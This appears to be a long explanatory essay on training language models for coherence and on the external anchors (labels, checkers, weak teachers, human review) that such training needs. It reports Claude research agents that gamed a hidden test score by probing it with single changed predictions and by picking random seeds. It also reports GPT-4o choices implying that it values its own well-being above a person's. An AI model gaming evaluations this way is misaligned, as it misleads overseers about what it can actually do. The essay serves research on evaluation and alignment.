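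The American Declaration of Independence said that all men are created equal, but many of its signers owned slaves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, made this contradiction the center of a famous speech in 1852. His argument was powerful because his audience already accepted the principle and only had to be persuaded to apply it.

But one can remove a contradiction between a principle and a judgment by changing either one. Like the slaveholder in the example, some defenders of slavery kept the judgment and changed the principle. Senator John C. Calhoun told the Senate in 1848 that it was false that all men are born free and equal. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, said that the founders had been wrong about equality and that the new government rested on the opposite idea.

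Qiu and colleagues could reply that these defenses relied on false claims about the abilities of Black people, and that Douglass's writing was evidence against those claims. This is a good reply to Stephens, although it relies partly on observation. It works less well against George Fitzhugh, who argued in the 1850s that slavery was good for laborers of any race. His view avoided the inconsistency of defending slavery for only one race, but most people today would find it worse than a view that did so.

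Enslaved people didn't need to find an inconsistency to know that something was wrong. Much of the disagreement over slavery was about whose judgments counted, and a search for coherence takes the answer to that question as given. Current models are not a fair test of the historical claim, because their training text is full of modern condemnations of slavery. A better test would be to train a model only on text written before abolitionism was widespread, search for its most coherent moral views, and see whether slavery is wrong according to those views.

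Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available evidence picks out a single best equilibrium. They do think it greatly narrows the search.

### Whether moral truths form a system

The comparison with relativity assumes that moral truths fit together as physical ones do. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) doubts this. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth out there in the world" and that lies don't fit into it. If Amodei is right, a model could use the truths it has to fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training data.

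Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to show how this works. A tic-tac-toe grid contains a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose a model has learned that there is exactly one x, that it is in neither the top nor the bottom row, and that it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. The model can then infer, without being told, that the x is not in the right-hand column. Factual truths constrain one another in this way because they describe a single world.

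Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, hold that there are several distinct values, that these often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed order of priority settles every conflict. At least one of two conflicting factual beliefs must be wrong, but a person may have real moral reasons both to be honest and to be kind even when she can't be both. If she rightly chooses one, she can still regret what she gave up. Queloz concludes that if pluralists are right, it will be harder for a model to infer missing moral truths from the ones it has.

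This argument needs some qualification, because "honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason not to" can both be true. Pluralism instead casts doubt on the inference from such reasons to a verdict, since knowing everything that counts for and against telling her may not settle whether to do it.

Some moral inferences still hold. If two cases differ in no morally relevant way, they should get the same verdict, so a model that condemns an act by one company and excuses the same act by another has probably made a mistake. A model can also fill some gaps without deducing the answer from a principle. If it has seen how someone handled fifty conflicts between honesty and kindness, it might predict the next one fairly well. When ICM labeled which chatbot responses were more helpful and harmless, its labels worked about as well as people's, so these judgments must have some pattern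 that a model can pick up. But that is evidence about predicting what people approve of, which is different from finding out what is right.

The argument also depends on pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians think there is ultimately one value, and Queloz notes that the psychologist Joshua Greene finds utilitarianism attractive for AI partly because it seems to offer consistency. A developer who chose utilitarianism for that reason would be deciding a moral question on the basis of convenience.

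If pluralists are right, training for coherence could do harm when a developer treats every clash between values as a contradiction and makes the model drop one side, because this removes considerations that matter. Kaleido, a model from 2024, avoids this by listing the competing values. Given "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", it generates 100 considerations, filters them, and scores how relevant each is and whether it supports or opposes the act, so it can keep both honesty and the friend's well-being. However, GPT-4 wrote the training data, about 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations, so a relevance score mostly reflects how likely GPT-4 would have been to mention that value.

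Queloz adds that the more values conflict, the more a person must decide for herself what is most important. Even someone who always followed an AI's advice would have to decide when and how to act on it. That seems true but not very comforting, since a person who decided only when and how to act would have handed most of the important decisions to the AI.

These questions are hard to settle because there is no agreed test for moral judgments. Queloz cites a study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of a professional ethicist in The New York Times. The ratings show that people found the advice convincing, but no one can check whether it works by running it, as they could with a program.

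### Training on written principles

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants coherence training to promote good values should start from a prior that already has them. Such a prior gives deceptive answers a low probability, so a search for coherence will tend to avoid them. This approach extends the good values already in the prior but doesn't explain where they come from. Qiu and colleagues also warn that when the prior is only slightly off, over-optimization may reduce accuracy very little but can still do unlimited damage to alignment.

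Developers usually supply the values in writing. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, in 2022:

1. Give a helpful model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer.
2. Pick one of 16 written principles at random and ask the model to criticize its answer by that principle.
3. Have the model rewrite the answer, and repeat with other principles.
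4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
5. Have the new model write pairs of answers, and ask a model which of each pair better fits a principle.
6. Train a reward model on these choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose the principles in what they described as a fairly ad hoc way. They also decided which cases to cover, though people wrote only about 42,500 of the roughly 183,000 harmful prompts and a model wrote the rest. The model interpreted the principles, judging what counted as harmful in a given answer and what a better answer would look like. Its interpretation came from its pretraining and from earlier human feedback.

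People judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. But the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for the largest models, rewriting without a written criticism worked about as well. So the improvement may have owed little to careful reasoning from principles. Too much training also led to over-optimization, with the assistant adding stock reassurances to its answers.

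The process resembles half of reflective equilibrium. The model adjusts its answers to fit the principles, but it never revises a principle because an answer is absurd. That is left to the developers, who can read the results and rewrite the list. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with the same structure. A model reasons about requests with the company's safety policies in its prompt, another model with access to the policies grades the results, and the first model trains on the best ones without the policies in the prompt.

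Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 replaces the earlier short list of principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons. Anthropic says that Claude, its model, uses the document to generate training examples and to rank possible responses. The company hopes Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses these values after careful thought, and says it wants to know where Claude disagrees.

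Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's endorsement of its constitution is not strong evidence that the constitution is right, because Claude was trained on it. The same would be true of any principles, good or bad, that a developer trained a model to accept. Some parts of the constitution are also not open to revision by the model. It lists a few things Claude should never do, such as help create biological weapons, even if Claude can't answer an argument against the rule. A philosopher seeking reflective equilibrium would be expected to follow such an argument, but fixed limits seem more sensible for a developer, who can't tell a moral discovery from a clever mistake or a manipulation.

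### Consistent preferences that people reject

Models can also acquire consistent preferences that nobody wrote down. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving money or saving lives. They asked about each pair in both orders and many times over. They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices:

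P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. No set of averages and variances would fit random or circular choices well.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. Their choices were more decisive, and the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 percent for the largest. Some of these preferences were objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Consistency made such preferences easier to measure but did not prevent them.

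The exchange rate of ten to one is less solid than the finding of consistency. To get it, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If a is the slope of the curves and b is the gap between the two countries for equal numbers of lives, then

exchange rate = e^(b/a)

With a gap of 1.15, the rate is about 10 if the slope is 0.5, but only about 3 if the slope is 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore appear to value lives very unequally, even if its preference between the countries is modest.

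A forced choice also leaves no room to say that the lives matter equally. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model that always picks the first option, regardless of its content, as indifferent, but this could be a habit that reflects no preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values models express in surveys are unstable when the format of the questions changes. This suggests that a model can be consistent within one format and inconsistent across several, so a developer should check whether preferences measured in one format predict what the model does when it advises someone or carries out a task. The finding doesn't show that the preferences in *Utility Engineering* are an illusion, since random answers would have produced more cycles.

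Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a small Llama model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They used a language model to simulate members with profiles based on US census data, then fine-tuned the Llama model to match the assembly's choices. Its preferences moved toward the assembly's, including on questions outside the training set, and its political bias fell. The new preferences had a better claim to represent the public than the old ones, although no actual citizens had voted on them.

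## Which external anchors coherence training needs

The simulated citizens' assembly changed the Llama model's preferences by supplying choices from outside it. It was an external anchor, which means any input to training or testing that does not come from the model's own current outputs. But another language model played the assembly's members, and it may have had many of the same biases as the Llama model. An anchor needs more than an outside origin, and the objections to coherentism suggest what:

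1. It must have some credibility of its own. C. I. Lewis's witnesses make a story more probable only if each report, taken alone, does so at least slightly.
2. Its errors must not be the model's errors. A witness who repeats another's mistake gives nobody a further reason to believe it.
3. It must cover the questions on which rival systems differ. Fingerprints don't help a detective if both suspects would have left them.

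### Kinds of anchor

| Anchor | Where it enters | What it rules out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the pretrained model | Penalty during training | Answers the pretrained model finds very improbable | Keeps the pretrained model's mistakes |
| Hand-written logical constraints | Search for labels | Contradictory labelings | Leaves every consistent falsehood |
| A few ground-truth labels | Training, or the choice between labelings | Labelings that get those questions wrong | Wrong labels, or too few on disputed questions |
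| Labels on easier tasks | Training | Features that already fail on easy questions | Leaves rivals that go wrong only on hard questions |
| Program or proof checkers | Reward, or filter on training data | Programs that fail their tests, invalid proofs | The test or theorem may not express what the developer wanted |
| Results from tools or experiments | Prompt, reward or new training data | Beliefs that conflict with the result | Faulty measurements, or experiments that test nothing in dispute |
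| Human review | Labels, rewards or inspection of outputs | Errors that people notice | Errors that people share or cannot see |
| Labels held back for testing | Testing only | Nothing in training, but they expose a bad result | Repeated use, or test questions unlike the real ones |

The pull toward the pretrained model does worst on the second requirement, because self-training starts with the same errors. Developers usually apply it by subtracting from the reward a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the original probabilities. Training then settles where

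new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/λ)

On the question where 40 percent of a model's samples gave one wrong answer and 30 percent gave the correct one, training with a reward of 1 for the majority answer and λ = 1 raises the wrong answer's share to 64 percent and lowers the correct answer's to 18 percent. Without the penalty, the wrong answer's share would keep rising toward 100 percent. Much like mixing in answers from the starting prompt, the penalty limits the damage but does not correct the mistake.

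Logical constraints can remove a huge number of labelings and still leave many. For 20 claims and their negations, requiring exactly one of each pair to be true cuts the possible labelings from about a trillion to about a million, only one of which is correct. But a constraint can be very useful when the model is already right about most of the claims, because a confident answer to one question can then correct a hesitant answer to another. Shrivastava and colleagues took the answers a model gave without seeing examples, made them consistent, and fine-tuned the model on the result. This alone nearly matched training on ground-truth labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, though not for TruthfulQA, where the constraint came from the correct answers.

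Program and proof checkers come closest to meeting the second requirement, since their results don't depend on what the model believes. A proof checker establishes that a conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If the model writes both a program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

Tools and experiments can supply facts more recent than the pretraining text. If a model still names an official who has left office, one search can correct the name. A coherence check can then flag the model's answers about the official's deputies and plans, which no longer fit. But training for coherence might instead reject the new fact, since changing one answer is easier than changing ten. Thagard's principle of data priority gives observations extra weight for this reason.

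Human review works where people can judge the answers. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing but not more accurate. In that case, the model picked up the reviewers' errors, which had been separate from its own at first.

### How many labels it takes to choose

Suppose that a search for coherence has left K labelings. One of them is correct, and each of the others is wrong on at least a share d of the questions. The developer checks n questions at random. A given rival gets them all right with a probability of at most (1 − d)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−dn). There are fewer than K rivals, so the chance that any of them survives is less than K · e^(−dn). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

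n = (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / d

With 1,000 labelings, a d of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, this is (6.9 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 100 labels. A million labelings would need only about 170, but halving d to 0.05 with the original 1,000 would require about 200. The number of labels needed therefore depends more on how close the rivals are to the truth than on how many there are. CCS leaves open the choice between a labeling and its negation, but one correct label is enough to make it, because the two differ on every question.

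The formula also shows that coherence helps by shortening the list of possible labelings. A set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings. If none have been excluded, then by the formula the developer needs about 7,000 labels, seven times the number of questions, to rule out those with a tenth or more of the answers wrong. A few labels are enough only after the list has been shortened in some other way. Balcan and Blum's *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* develops a general theory of how to combine plentiful unlabeled data with scarce labels.

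A pretrained prior can shorten the list without anyone writing it out. The developer picks the most probable labeling that agrees with every check, and ln(1/P) replaces ln K in the formula, where P is the prior probability of the correct labeling. (The proof divides δ among the labelings in proportion to their prior probabilities.) If the prior gives the correct answer to each of 1,000 questions a probability of 0.99, about 130 checks are enough to limit the errors to 10 percent. If that probability is 0.9, the formula gives nearly 1,100 checks, which is more than the number of questions.

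For 500 checks, this method guarantees 97 percent accuracy with the better prior and 78 percent with the worse one. The bound that Qiu and colleagues published guarantees 63 percent with the better prior and nothing with the worse one. They differ partly because this method discards any labeling that fails even one check, while theirs allows some failures in exchange for a higher prior probability.

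Choosing which questions to check can save even more labels. If the developer can always find a question on which the remaining labelings split evenly, each answer removes half of them, and ten answers are enough to single out one of 1,000 labelings. In practice such questions may not exist, but the developer can still skip any question on which all the remaining labelings agree, because its answer can't help choose between them.

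#### When the labels are wrong

Suppose that each yes-or-no label is wrong with probability η, independently of the question. The developer can no longer discard a labeling for one disagreement, and instead keeps the one that agrees with the most labels. The number of labels that suffices is then

n = (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / [d · (√(1 − η) − √η)²]

| Accuracy of each label | Labels for K = 1,000, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 |
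|---|---|
| 100% | about 100 |
| 90% | about 250 |
| 80% | about 500 |
| 60% | about 4,900 |
| 50% | no number is enough |

The people who guessed whether a man had written a blog post were 60 percent accurate. If their errors had been random, a few thousand of their labels could still have identified the right labeling.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a rival labeling is wrong on 10 percent of the questions, and the labeler makes the same mistake on 60 percent of those but gets everything else right. The labeler is 94 percent accurate overall, but on the disputed questions 60 percent of the labels match the rival, so collecting more of them will make the developer more confident in the wrong labeling. A labeler's accuracy on the disputed questions therefore matters more than its overall accuracy.

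#### When the labels come from easier questions

If all the labels are on easy questions, d is the share of easy questions that a rival gets wrong. Labels on easy arithmetic will quickly exclude a labeling based on whether a question has an odd number of letters, but they cannot exclude one that matches what a competent person would say, because it is right on every easy question and so its d is zero. If 20 of the 999 rivals are wrong only on hard questions, unlimited labels on easy questions still leave the developer with 21 candidates, those 20 and the correct labeling.

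This may help explain why Canavan and colleagues got such uneven results when they combined easy labels with CCS, since political leaning doesn't affect which of two numbers is larger.

#### When the truth is not on the list

The search may also have discarded the correct labeling, in which case labels can only help the developer pick one of the better remaining candidates. Measuring the accuracy of all 1,000 candidates to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, takes up to ln(2K/δ)/(2 × 0.05²) labels, or about 2,100 with K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The top-scoring candidate is then at most 10 points less accurate than the best one on the list. If the best is only 70 percent accurate, the developer will learn that none of the candidates is good but will not get a better one.

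Training on labels can do more than select one of the candidates. It may also teach the model something that no candidate contained, as Shrivastava and colleagues' larger sets of ground-truth labels probably did.

### Adding a few labels to self-training

In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured what a small number of labels adds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, rewarding correct answers where they had labels and using signals such as majority votes elsewhere. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general reasoning.

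| Training data | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabeled, rewarding self-certainty | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, simply mixed, rewarding majority answers | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, with TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labeled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled, with TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
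| 45,000 labeled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Simply mixing labeled and unlabeled questions achieved little. The best such mixture raised the mathematics score 0.6 points above training on labels alone, and the one with majority voting lowered it slightly. Correct rewards on 1,000 labeled questions don't stop a model from reinforcing popular errors on 3,000 unlabeled ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) likewise warns against training on a model's reasoning for every unlabeled question.

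TraPO uses the labeled questions to decide which unlabeled ones to trust:

1. At first, train only on the labeled questions.
2. In each pass through the data, record every question's pass rate. This is the share of sampled answers that match the correct answer, or the majority answer if the question has no label.
3. Average the records of the labeled questions into a reference curve.
4. Select the unlabeled questions whose curves are most similar to it, and add them to the reference.
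5. Train on the labeled questions and the selected unlabeled ones, and repeat.

With this selection, adding 3,000 unlabeled questions to 1,000 labeled ones improved mathematics performance by 3.2 points, almost as much as the 3.7 points that another 3,000 labeled questions would have added.

The gain per label fell quickly. The first 1,000 labels raised the mathematics score by 20.4 points, or about 2 points per 100 labels. The next 3,000 added about 0.12 points per 100, and the last 41,000 added about 0.006. But self-training without labels raised the score nearly as much as the first 1,000 labels did, so most of that initial gain probably came from ability the model already had. Compared with the best run without labels, 1,000 labels added 1.1 points alone and 4.3 points with TraPO, or 0.11 and 0.43 points per 100 labels.

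The selection can still let popular errors through. TraPO compares curves by cosine similarity, for which 1 means the same shape. If the reference curve rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, an unlabeled question on which a popular wrong answer grows from 40 to 50 to 60 percent of the samples scores 0.988. The method seems to work because most errors don't behave like this. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the tenth of unlabeled questions with the most similar curves did over 40 percent better than the tenth with the least similar. That correlation could fail on a subject where the model has a consistent misconception.

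According to the TraPO paper's abstract, TraPO with 4,000 labels beats training with 45,000 labels on every benchmark. But in the paper's results, TraPO has a slightly higher average in mathematics and lower scores on AIME 2024 and AMC. With Llama 3.1 8B, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps while TraPO kept improving, so the benefit extends beyond one family of models.

Yang and colleagues also paired 1,000 labeled mathematics questions with 1,000 unlabeled questions from other subjects. When they simply mixed the two and rewarded self-certainty, the model scored slightly lower than one trained on the same questions without labels, with 38.6 versus 39.2 in mathematics and 51.9 versus 53.4 on the other tests. TraPO reached 41.0 and 56.9. The differences are small, but they suggest that labels in one subject do not automatically anchor another.

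A stronger model's judgment can replace the majority vote. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) had a judge model rate a student's reasoning on unlabeled questions. Combining these ratings with checkable rewards on labeled questions raised scores by 5 to 10 points on several reasoning tasks. The checkable rewards made training on the judge's ratings more stable, while the ratings helped the student with related tasks. The judge is also an anchor because its ratings do not come from the student, but it would not correct a mistake common in both models' training text.

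### Easier tasks and weaker teachers

Easy-to-hard generalization relies on labels for easier questions when nobody can label the hard ones. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trains on labels from a weaker model, which stands in for people who will supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the weak-to-strong experiment in 2023. A model at about the level of GPT-4 learned from the labels of one at the level of GPT-2 and ended up better than its teacher. Researchers measure this by

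performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70, and a student with correct labels 80, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned something about the task. The teacher's scattered mistakes don't fit any pattern the student has learned, so it may not copy them. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of this in which weak labels bring out a feature the strong model already has. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for another simplified model, that a good pretrained starting point lets the student improve at first, but that the teacher's bias then limits how much it can improve.

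More teacher labels can even do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. With enough labels, the student presumably learns to reproduce its teacher's mistakes.

#### Learning which labels to trust

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, combine labels for easier questions with labels from a weak teacher. Using questions with known answers, they train a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether the teacher is right. They then use the network to rate the teacher's labels on a different dataset, and train the student on the highest-rated ones. For mathematics, the known answers came from MATH, the teacher labeled harder competition problems, and the researchers tested the student on AIME. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

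| Student and test | No training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, chess puzzles | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtered labels often improved the student nearly as much as correct ones. On AIME, they gave 89 to 92 percent of the improvement that correct labels gave, although the teacher in the table scored only about 4 percent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the untrained student's score rather than the teacher's, which is a stricter test when the student starts out ahead of the teacher.

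The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because randomly chosen weak labels already recovered 73 to 85 percent. In addition, about 31 percent of the solutions that passed the filter were wrong. Much of the gain must have come from something other than accurate labels, perhaps practice at this kind of problem.

In chess, the Qwen student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones, mainly because of which puzzles the filter chose. Training on the same puzzles with the official correct moves gave nearly the same score, 43.6 percent. The chess filter's task was also easier because it had been trained on puzzles of the same kind. Filtering was less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

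Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a small sample from the new dataset to decide how strict the filter should be. If a developer checks n labels above some trust score and finds a share r wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

r + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

This bound requires more checked labels than necessary. Even if every checked label is correct, the formula requires 150 of them to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 10 percent of the labels being sampled are wrong. About 30 are enough, because if 10 percent were wrong, 30 random labels would all be correct only about 4 percent of the time. If a developer tries 100 cutoffs and wants the guarantee to cover all of them, the formula requires about 380 checked labels above each cutoff.

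#### Agents that search for better methods

Jiaxin Wen, first author of the ICM paper, also worked with Qiu and colleagues on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt to automate this research. They used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, and recovered at best 23 percent of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97 percent in five days.

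One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93 percent, starts with CCS. It picks either the probe's labeling or its negation, whichever agrees with more of the teacher's labels. Even poor labels can settle that choice if there are enough of them and their errors are independent. The method then gives more weight to examples where the probe and the teacher agree.

How far such methods generalize is uncertain. The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming. One worked in both, and the other only in mathematics. When they tried another of the best ideas with Claude Sonnet 4 and their production training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly, since they tried only one way of asking for them.

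The experiment also shows how held-out test labels can stop being independent. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions and see their score as often as they liked. Some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose to learn the correct label. Others tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next one.

Selection can mislead even without such tricks. If 1,000 models guess at random on 500 yes-or-no questions, the best will score about 57 percent. So a developer who uses test labels to stop training early or choose a method needs a second labeled set to measure the result. That set must not have been used for any choice. Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, because some shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions from the same source.

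### Whether the pretrained prior is anchor enough

Qiu and colleagues think the pretrained prior already anchors coherence training. ICM's results support this view for tasks where the model already knows the answers and truth is salient. On those tasks, adding 2,000 correct labels helps little. The weak-to-strong results also support this view, since a student could not do better than a poor teacher without knowledge of its own.

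Yang and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for agreeing with itself will reinforce its mistakes unless labeled examples interrupt the process. Canavan and colleagues worry more that, where nobody can supply labels, a failure could stay hidden until it did serious harm. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple methods they tested to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because a consistent and salient human belief may be wrong.

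The two sides may disagree more about whether a developer can tell that the prior has worked than about what it can do. Qiu and colleagues recommend using no more unlabeled questions than the number of comparable, reliable examples the model has seen, which could be small in a specialized area. When the right number is unclear, they suggest searching for it, assuming the developer can evaluate the answers. Their precautions therefore require outside checks, though perhaps not many.

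The number of answers a developer must check depends on how rare the error is. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error at least once, when it affects a share f of the answers, the developer must check about 3/f answers at random. That means about 300 checks for an error in 1 percent of answers, and about 30,000 for an error in 1 of every 10,000. More checks won't help if reviewers can't recognize the error, either because they believe the same falsehood the model produces or because they can't follow its reasoning.

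For such cases, a developer can build tests with known answers, such as programs with planted flaws, or, for forecasts, wait for the outcomes. Canavan and colleagues recommend evaluation datasets that contain the difficulties a method is supposed to overcome, including salient features other than truth. They warn that real tasks may have other difficulties, so a method could pass these tests and still fail in use.

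How often to repeat the checks depends on the training. If a fixed model labels a dataset once, checking one good sample of the labels may be enough to decide whether to use them. But when a model keeps training on its own changing answers, a check soon goes out of date. If a developer had checked Shafayat and colleagues' model at its peak on DAPO and then kept training, the final model would have been much worse than the one they checked.
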